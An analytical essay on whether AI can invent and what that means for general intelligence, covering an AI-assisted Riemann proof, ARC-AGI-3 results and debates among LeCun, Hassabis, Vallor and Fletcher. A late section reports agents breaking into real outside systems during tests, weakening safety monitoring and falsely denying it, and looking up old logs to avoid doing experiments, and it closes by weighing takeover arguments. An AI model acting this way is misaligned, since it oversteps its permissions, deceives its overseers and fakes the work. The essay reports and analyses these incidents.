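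Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had said in March that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. The proof may have made such a connection. In October he still thought the hypothesis was beyond AI. The proof alone doesn't show whether his forecast failed because AI was more inventive than he thought or because the problem needed less invention than people assumed.

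### A map of five proofs

In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* (2026), Tony Zador tried to measure how widely the Riemann proof ranges across mathematics by comparing five proofs that exist in Lean. Two of them, on the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes, came from work with AI. People had found the other three, including the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

A program sorted about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields by title and topic. It then assigned each file of Lean code to a field, using the file's name and the names of the results inside, so that every step of a proof belonged to a field. Zador calculated two figures from these classifications.

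- The effective number of fields is N if a proof's steps are spread evenly over N fields, and lower if they are concentrated in a few. The Riemann proof scored 12.
- The share of cross-field links counts how often a step uses another step from a different field. For the Riemann proof, this was 29%.

Both figures were the highest of the five. They support the earlier claim by Tao and others that AI proofs draw on more areas than human ones. But most of the argument still stays within a field. With the steps spread evenly over 12 fields and linked at random, about 92% of the links would cross between fields.

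Zador warns that a non-mathematician made the map, with Claude's help, and that the sorting was automatic. The sorting was cruder for Navier–Stokes and Fermat's Last Theorem than for the other three. Five proofs is also a very small sample, and a proof of 17 million lines has more room to draw on different fields than a short one. The number of fields is a choice, much like snippet length in the Creativity Index. More links would cross a boundary if there were 350 narrow fields instead of 35, and very few would if there were only two broad ones.

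McBurnett reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, have rewritten the proof in about 300,000 lines, making it roughly 58 times shorter. This may soon allow a better comparison. If the shorter version still covers 12 fields, the argument itself has that breadth, but if it covers only four, much of the breadth came from detours in the original proof.

### Recombination on a scale people can't match

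The simplest reading of these results is that AI has become extremely good at recombination. Zador compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which it won by searching further than a person could. On this view, the axioms determine in advance which statements are theorems, and finding a proof means searching an enormous number of possible arguments for one that works.

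The comparison with brute force is overstated. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that an algorithm can in principle find the right proof by checking every possible one in a fixed formal system. But there are already too many possible texts to check at a length of a few dozen symbols, and this proof has millions of lines, so Claude must have been choosing which few paths to follow. Felin called this choice the hard part of recombination, and thought that people make it using a theory of what might work.

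Patel now accepts that models make discoveries by connecting ideas, at least where a computer can check the answer. By November 2026, Patel was describing current systems as producing hundreds of important results in mathematics through "search-and-match discovery", which had seemed to be missing in 2023. Patel has also changed position on AI research, which Patel thinks depends on the same mixture of persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields.

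AI's results can be recombinations and still be as inventive as human work. Most patents also combine existing technologies, and Strassen built his matrix multiplication method from ordinary arithmetic.

### Whether it amounts to invention

Some critics accept that the outputs are new but deny that AI has invented anything. Mind Matters News' *Horizontal Innovation Requires More Than Novel Outputs*, by the engineer Georgios Mappouras, distinguishes a new output from a new algorithm. A chess program may find a move nobody has seen, but people invented the algorithm that found it. Mappouras thinks the same is true of language models and evolutionary programs. (The article's publisher is a centre that defends human exceptionalism.)

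The distinction works for a chess move, but it fails when the output is itself an algorithm. Mappouras gives the fast Fourier transform, a quick way to break a signal into frequencies, as an example of true algorithmic novelty. AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying matrices also qualifies, though it is less important, and so do Lion and the learning rule that Oh and colleagues' system discovered. Mappouras could object that people designed the search that produced these algorithms, but that standard would also disqualify human inventors, who didn't design their own brains.

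In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Giorgio Franceschelli and Mirco Musolesi (2026) accept that agents built on language models already produce valuable, novel and surprising things by combining and exploring. They deny that such agents can reach transformational creativity, Boden's term for changing the rules of a field.

1. An agent acts through tools, and tools that people designed reflect the current understanding of a field.
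2. An agent can also write new tools, which might in theory change the field.
3. But a language model writes those tools, and it is a probabilistic model of what people have written.
4. It therefore fills gaps in the existing space and doesn't transform it.

The third step is the weak one. A model of human language can produce something nobody has said, even if each step it takes is ordinary. If a model takes 1,000 steps, each with a 90% probability, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.9^1000, or about 1 in 10^46. Franceschelli and Musolesi also make an exception for models whose later training has pushed them away from the human pattern. Reinforcement learning can do this, and most leading models go through it.

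Their conclusion may be right about what agents have done so far, even if their argument doesn't show that agents can't do more. They suggest that a new programming paradigm or a new kind of geometry would count as transformational, and none of the 2026 results is clearly of that kind. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, finds "very little evidence" that current systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that current systems solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

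Both are right, because they are talking about different achievements. Niels Henrik Abel proved in the 1820s that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained which equations can be solved by a formula, and the ideas he created to do so transformed algebra. *Will AI kill us all* observes that mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's framework is now fundamental. The Riemann proof looks more like Abel's achievement than Galois's, but few people would say Abel invented nothing.

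### Results without understanding

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can grasp, share and learn from. For most of history, mathematicians could not prove a theorem without understanding the ideas that made it true. With a formal proof that no human can follow, they can be certain that a theorem is true without understanding why.

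This was a fair description when Alpöge released the proof. He had a version of more than 250,000 pages in ordinary mathematical writing, but he didn't publish it. Kevin Buzzard, a leading user of Lean, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Zador suggests that people feel they understand something when they have a theory small enough to run in their heads, and this proof was far too large for that.

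Mathematicians began shortening the proof at once. By 30 November, according to McBurnett, there was a 265-page exposition, a 45-page outline of the shortened proof and a 73-page readable account that identifies the steps still taken on trust. The company Axiom had extended the method to whole families of related problems, though its result still depended on three published theorems that nobody had formalised in the same project. People did most of this work with AI. The proof is hard to dismiss as an empty triumph when others were building on it within ten days. Yates's point about the hundreds of results that depended on the hypothesis also holds whether or not anyone understands the proof.

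Understanding a result may still be slower than proving it. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao describes how mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality, replace the first proof with the right one, and connect the result to related ones. He calls this canonicalization and thinks it is the stage that AI tools can speed up least. According to *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026), Tao considers AI strong at generating proofs and quickly improving at checking them, but thinks people are still necessary for the later stages.

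A lack of understanding is a good reason to want a better proof, but it doesn't show that nobody invented anything. Thompson's evolved chip could distinguish two tones even though he couldn't explain how.

### Dividing the credit

Tao also points out that the models' training data come from theories that people spent centuries refining. The AI results therefore rest on much human work that their title pages may not mention. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the mathematician Tim Gowers says of the disproof of Erdős's conjecture that the model used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but that no human should get credit for the solution itself.

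Many mathematicians oppose giving machines any credit. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands have signed since June 2026, states that credit and responsibility belong to people. OpenAI has signed its recent papers with only the company's name, Anthropic has listed Claude as an author, and Google DeepMind still names its researchers. David Holmes, who helped write the declaration, told Quanta Magazine that authorship includes having the idea, writing the text, answering questions and taking responsibility for mistakes. A language model can do only some of these.

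For the Riemann hypothesis, credit is unusually hard to divide between Alpöge and Claude. Alpöge had planned to work on the problem since he was a student. He chose the direction, brought two ideas together in a simplified setting and found the right analogy for the full problem. By his account, Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He works for Anthropic, which benefits if Claude gets the credit, but he also had an obvious reason to claim more of it for himself. Quanta Magazine judged that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the AI.

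To find out how much the guidance mattered, somebody could give Claude the statement of the hypothesis and the mathematics available on 6 October, with no hints, and see whether it reached a proof. The model's earlier failure suggests that guidance mattered, but OpenAI's results of 6 October were not yet available then, and the models may also have improved since.

The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to pay $1 million for the proof, and its rules date from before AI, according to its president, Martin Bridson (quoted in Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*).

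## What a limit on creativity would mean for general intelligence

AI has now helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but a system can excel at mathematics and still lack general intelligence. In the abstract of his 2021 talk, Fletcher doubted that general intelligence exists, calling the difference between human and computer creation a case study in why there is "no reason to believe" in it. He added that computer AI could take over the globe only in partnership with machines built on different hardware, which humans would first have to invent.

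A difference in procedure doesn't by itself support either conclusion. A pocket calculator and a child with a pencil multiply in different ways and get the same answer. Fletcher also needs the premise that no computer procedure can produce the results that human procedures produce. His argument about logic gates was supposed to establish that premise.

Fletcher's conclusion that nothing has general intelligence is odd even if computers can't invent and people can, because the obvious inference is that people have a more general intelligence than computers do. In Ohio State Alumni Magazine, he compares the brain to a leg, which can walk, kick, jump and climb stairs, and AI to a wheel, which only moves forward faster. He thinks AI speeds up one function of the brain and loses the rest, which implies that the brain is the all-purpose tool. To show that nothing has general intelligence, he would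 have to show that people also fail across a wide range of tasks, and losing to computers at chess is only one failure.

The claim about taking over the globe needs two more premises. One is that seizing power requires new tactics or technologies, not just good use of existing ones. The other is that computers could not get the missing inventions from people.

Whether general intelligence is a coherent idea is a separate question from whether computers could have it. Someone might find the idea hopelessly vague and still expect computers to outdo people at almost everything.

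### The no-free-lunch theorem

The best-known mathematical objection to general intelligence comes from the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for search methods in 1997. Roughly, the theorem means that no method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems.

Suppose every day is either sunny or rainy, and a forecaster sees two days' weather and predicts the third. There are 2^3 = 8 possible three-day records. Anna always predicts that the third day will be like the second, and Ben always predicts the opposite. Each is right for four of the eight records. Any other rule is also right for four, because each possible sequence for the first two days appears in two records, one ending in sun and one in rain.

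The version for search has the same form. Let f be a problem that gives every candidate solution a score, and let d be the list of scores that a method a finds in m tries, without trying any candidate twice. Then the sum

Σ P(d | f, m, a),

taken over every possible f, is the same for every method a. A clever method and a blind one find good scores equally often overall.

The theorem is correct, but it averages over every possible problem, and nearly all of those have no pattern to learn. For example, fewer than 1 in 500 long strings of zeros and ones can be compressed by ten or more digits. The real world is much more regular. If the weather stays the same from one day to the next 80% of the time, Anna, who predicts no change, is right 80% of the time, while Ben, who predicts a change, is right only 20% of the time.

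So the theorem rules out a mind that does better than chance on average across all conceivable worlds, but not one that does well at the many different tasks in this world, which share features such as objects that persist and causes that keep having the same effects. The theorem applies equally to brains and computers, so it can't support Fletcher's distinction between them.

### LeCun, Hassabis and Vallor

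In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. He pointed out that people are bad at chess because they can't remember enough of the possible continuations.

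Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree because of the no-free-lunch theorem. But he argued that brains and today's AI models are approximately Turing machines, which could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

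The appeal to Turing machines is the weaker part of this reply. A laptop with unlimited memory could also compute anything computable, but it won't learn chess until somebody programs it to. The invention of chess is better evidence, since evolution can hardly have prepared people specifically for that. By citing it, Hassabis also connects general intelligence with invention, as Fletcher does, though he expects computers to manage both.

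Much of the dispute between LeCun and Hassabis is about the word "general". LeCun denies that people can do everything well, but Hassabis never said they could. LeCun has a separate reason for doubting current AI, because he thinks language models can't cope with the complexity of the real world.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor, of the University of Edinburgh, made a broader attack in a 2026 talk at the Santa Fe Institute. Vallor wants scientists to help remove "general intelligence" from research and policy, as they once dropped phlogiston, the substance chemists thought burning things gave off. People would then ask which intelligent capabilities they and the planet need and don't yet have, instead of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive.

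The comparison fits if general intelligence is supposed to be a single thing inside a system that explains all its successes. The uneven abilities of current models count against there being such a thing. Hassabis complained in February 2026, as Mathrubhumi reported, that systems able to win gold medals in the International Mathematical Olympiad still sometimes made elementary mistakes. But many people use "general intelligence" only to describe how well something does across many tasks. In that sense it is like "athletic", which is vague but doesn't refer to a substance that might turn out not to exist. Vallor could still be right that policymakers would do better to ask about particular abilities.

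### A model that knows nothing after 1911

If the idea makes sense in this looser form, a test for it has to require more than stored knowledge. The Decoder reports that LeCun likes a saying, based on the work of the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know".

Hassabis proposed a demanding test of this kind at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes his definition of AGI as a system with "the full range of cognitive abilities that humans possess". In January he had called current systems "nowhere near" AGI, according to Fortune (2026). Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that by October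 he expected AGI within two to three years and still recommended the test.

General relativity is a hard case because physicists had so little evidence against Newton's theory of gravity. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that objects of different mass fall at the same rate. The one known anomaly was in the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun shifted by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicted, a discrepancy that takes more than 8,000 years to reach one degree. Astronomers had attributed it to an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan.

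*LLMs can't jump*, by Zahavy of Google DeepMind (2026), concludes from this history that language models could not have made Einstein's discovery. Zahavy thinks they are good at induction (generalising from many examples) and are quickly mastering deduction (working out what follows from given premises). But Einstein also needed abduction, which means inventing an explanation for something puzzling. He imagined a person in a closed lift who could not tell gravity from acceleration, and made this equivalence a principle of his theory. A program that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to reduce. Zahavy thinks such leaps require a realistic simulation of the physical world as well as language.

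This is convincing for a program that fits curves to the positions of planets. But a language model would also have read physicists' complaints about their own theories, and Zahavy accepts that it might notice the conflict between Newton's absolute time and the constant speed of light. So the argument depends on whether the model could propose a good way to resolve that conflict, and the lack of astronomical data doesn't settle this.

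The 1911 cutoff also makes the test easier than it sounds, because Einstein published an early version of the equivalence principle in 1907 and the model could be trained on it. Much of the remaining work was searching for the right mathematics. Einstein and Marcel Grossmann came close in 1913 but wrongly rejected nearly correct equations, which delayed them by two years. Zahavy thinks AI is well suited to that kind of search and could plausibly derive the theory from Einstein's physical assumptions. A cutoff of 1906 would better test whether a model could come up with the equivalence principle.

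#### Attempts with old texts

Several teams trained models on old texts in 2026, and none has come close to a major discovery. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in *Nature*, describes Machina Mirabilis, a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about the lift. It once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics without connecting the phenomena.

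Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, presented a larger model with 13 billion parameters, trained on English text from before 1931. They also tested whether models trained on such text could program in Python, a language that appeared 60 years later. Given some example programs and 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved a few problems. In the best solution, a model changed a plus sign to a minus to turn a function that encodes text with a cipher into one that decodes it.

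However, old texts are hard to date and clean, and some later information got into the training data. The model, which was supposed to have a 1930 cutoff, named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. Any success would therefore be suspect, because the answer might have been in its training data.

Failures are hard to interpret too, because these models know so little. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested GPT-1900 on 498 historical events from before its cutoff, and it got only 5.6% right under strict marking. We wouldn't expect a student who knew so little about the period to reform its physics. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could gather enough old text to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be far weaker than those of late 2026, so a shortage of old text may prevent anyone from running this test on a model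 as strong as the current ones.

Zhang reports another experiment, this one without old texts, in which Sendhil Mullainathan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. When they looked for the law of gravity it had learned, they found a different wrong law for each system, even though the model had plenty of data. But this model was specialised for orbits, and Zahavy mentions other programs that have rediscovered conservation laws from simulated motion. Mullainathan also called AI's disproof of Erdős's conjecture a real conceptual advance, because the AI introduced small new abstractions.

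Passing the 1911 test cleanly would be very strong evidence that a computer can do more than rearrange a field's accepted ideas. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 failed it too, so a computer's failure would be only weak evidence that it lacks general intelligence.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games, all of which ordinary people can solve. The games come with no instructions, so players have to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The nonprofit ARC Prize, which made the games, tested about 500 members of the public to find out how many moves each level normally takes.

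When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. By November they had solved it under one of ARC Prize's two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup uses the developer's own features, which keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

| Model | Standard setup | Developer's setup |
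|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79% | no score reported |

The September scores are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Mowshowitz reported the November ones. OpenAI had already reported the setup's effect on an earlier model's scores in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised the company for declaring the "AGI era" based on the 99.9%.

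The criticism is fair for comparing companies, because only the standard setup treats every model alike. But the higher score is still legitimate, because people also remember their reasoning from one move to the next, and a person who had to rely on brief notes after every move would probably do worse too.

GPT-6 Astra's score is less surprising than how few moves it needed. With the developer's setup, it used fewer moves than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI could finish the games. The model also invented a shorthand in its notes for each game's objects and rules.

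These results challenge Fletcher's view that computers need large amounts of data and that brains evolved to manage without it. Astra had trained on a vast amount of text, but within each new game it learned from less experience than people did. Fletcher's claim about volatile conditions is harder to test with these games, because each game's rules stay fixed and the same move always has the same effect. ARC Prize gives similar reasons for not calling Astra AGI and is now considering how to test open-ended innovation.

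### Whether AI is harmless unless someone prompts it

Fletcher gave Ohio State Alumni Magazine another reason not to fear an AI takeover. "If you don't want AI to do something, just don't prompt it," he said. He said that AI has no desires, can't initiate actions and can't make plans, because plans are stories.

Software can start an action without a new request, as a thermostat or an alarm clock does. Fletcher presumably means that the machine doesn't originate its goals. But even if people supply every goal, they may not foresee how the machine will pursue it.

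In 2026 several companies disclosed cases of this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet, and they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In October, according to ABC News, OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so.

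In a milder example, ARIA (2026), a British research agency, had agents work out the hidden rules of simulated worlds. When old logs were visible, some agents tried to look up earlier attempts instead of doing the experiments.

Fletcher is right that people started all these agents. None of the cases is evidence of a "grand diabolical plan", and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four. But breaking into a computer system takes a series of steps in a workable order, which is a plan in any ordinary sense and a narrative in Fletcher's. The agents chose steps that nobody had asked for. Not prompting them would have prevented the harm, but people would have gone without the work they wanted done. One person's restraint also wouldn't stop others from prompting agents.

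Hassabis thought in February that AI could plan over the short term but not the longer term. That limit would make an AI less likely to seek power gradually, though the incidents required only short plans.

### How much power needs new ideas

Even if no computer ever achieves transformational creativity, Boden's term for changing the rules of a field, computers could still have very large economic effects, because most paid work applies methods that somebody already knows. Programs are also easy to copy and can run around the clock. A thousand copies running nonstop work as many hours as 4,200 people with 40-hour weeks, although an hour of a program's work may be worth more or less than an hour of a person's.

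Much research would also speed up, if Weitzman was right that growth depends mainly on how fast people can turn potential ideas into usable ones. Fast recombination helps most where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and software, and less where every test takes months, as in trials of new drugs. Over decades, a lack of fundamentally new ideas might matter more. In Arthur's account, phenomena that people have learned to use, such as radio echoes, supply the parts for later combinations, and a civilisation that stopped finding new phenomena could eventually run short of parts.

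Doing harm takes even less originality. An attacker can succeed by finding familiar kinds of software flaw faster than defenders can repair them. Fletcher could answer that opponents adapt, so anyone who only reuses old tactics will eventually lose. That is reasonable for a long conflict between equals, but adapting takes time, and the Air Force's planning software was far faster than the human planners. Some of the software's plans would have failed, so speed would help most where a failed attempt has minor consequences.

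LeCun adds that an intelligent system doesn't necessarily want to dominate anyone. That makes a takeover on a machine's own initiative less likely, but it doesn't protect against people who want to dominate and have such a machine. Fletcher says that humans have "the monopoly on diabolical plans". If so, people could already supply the plans that an AI can't invent, without any new hardware.
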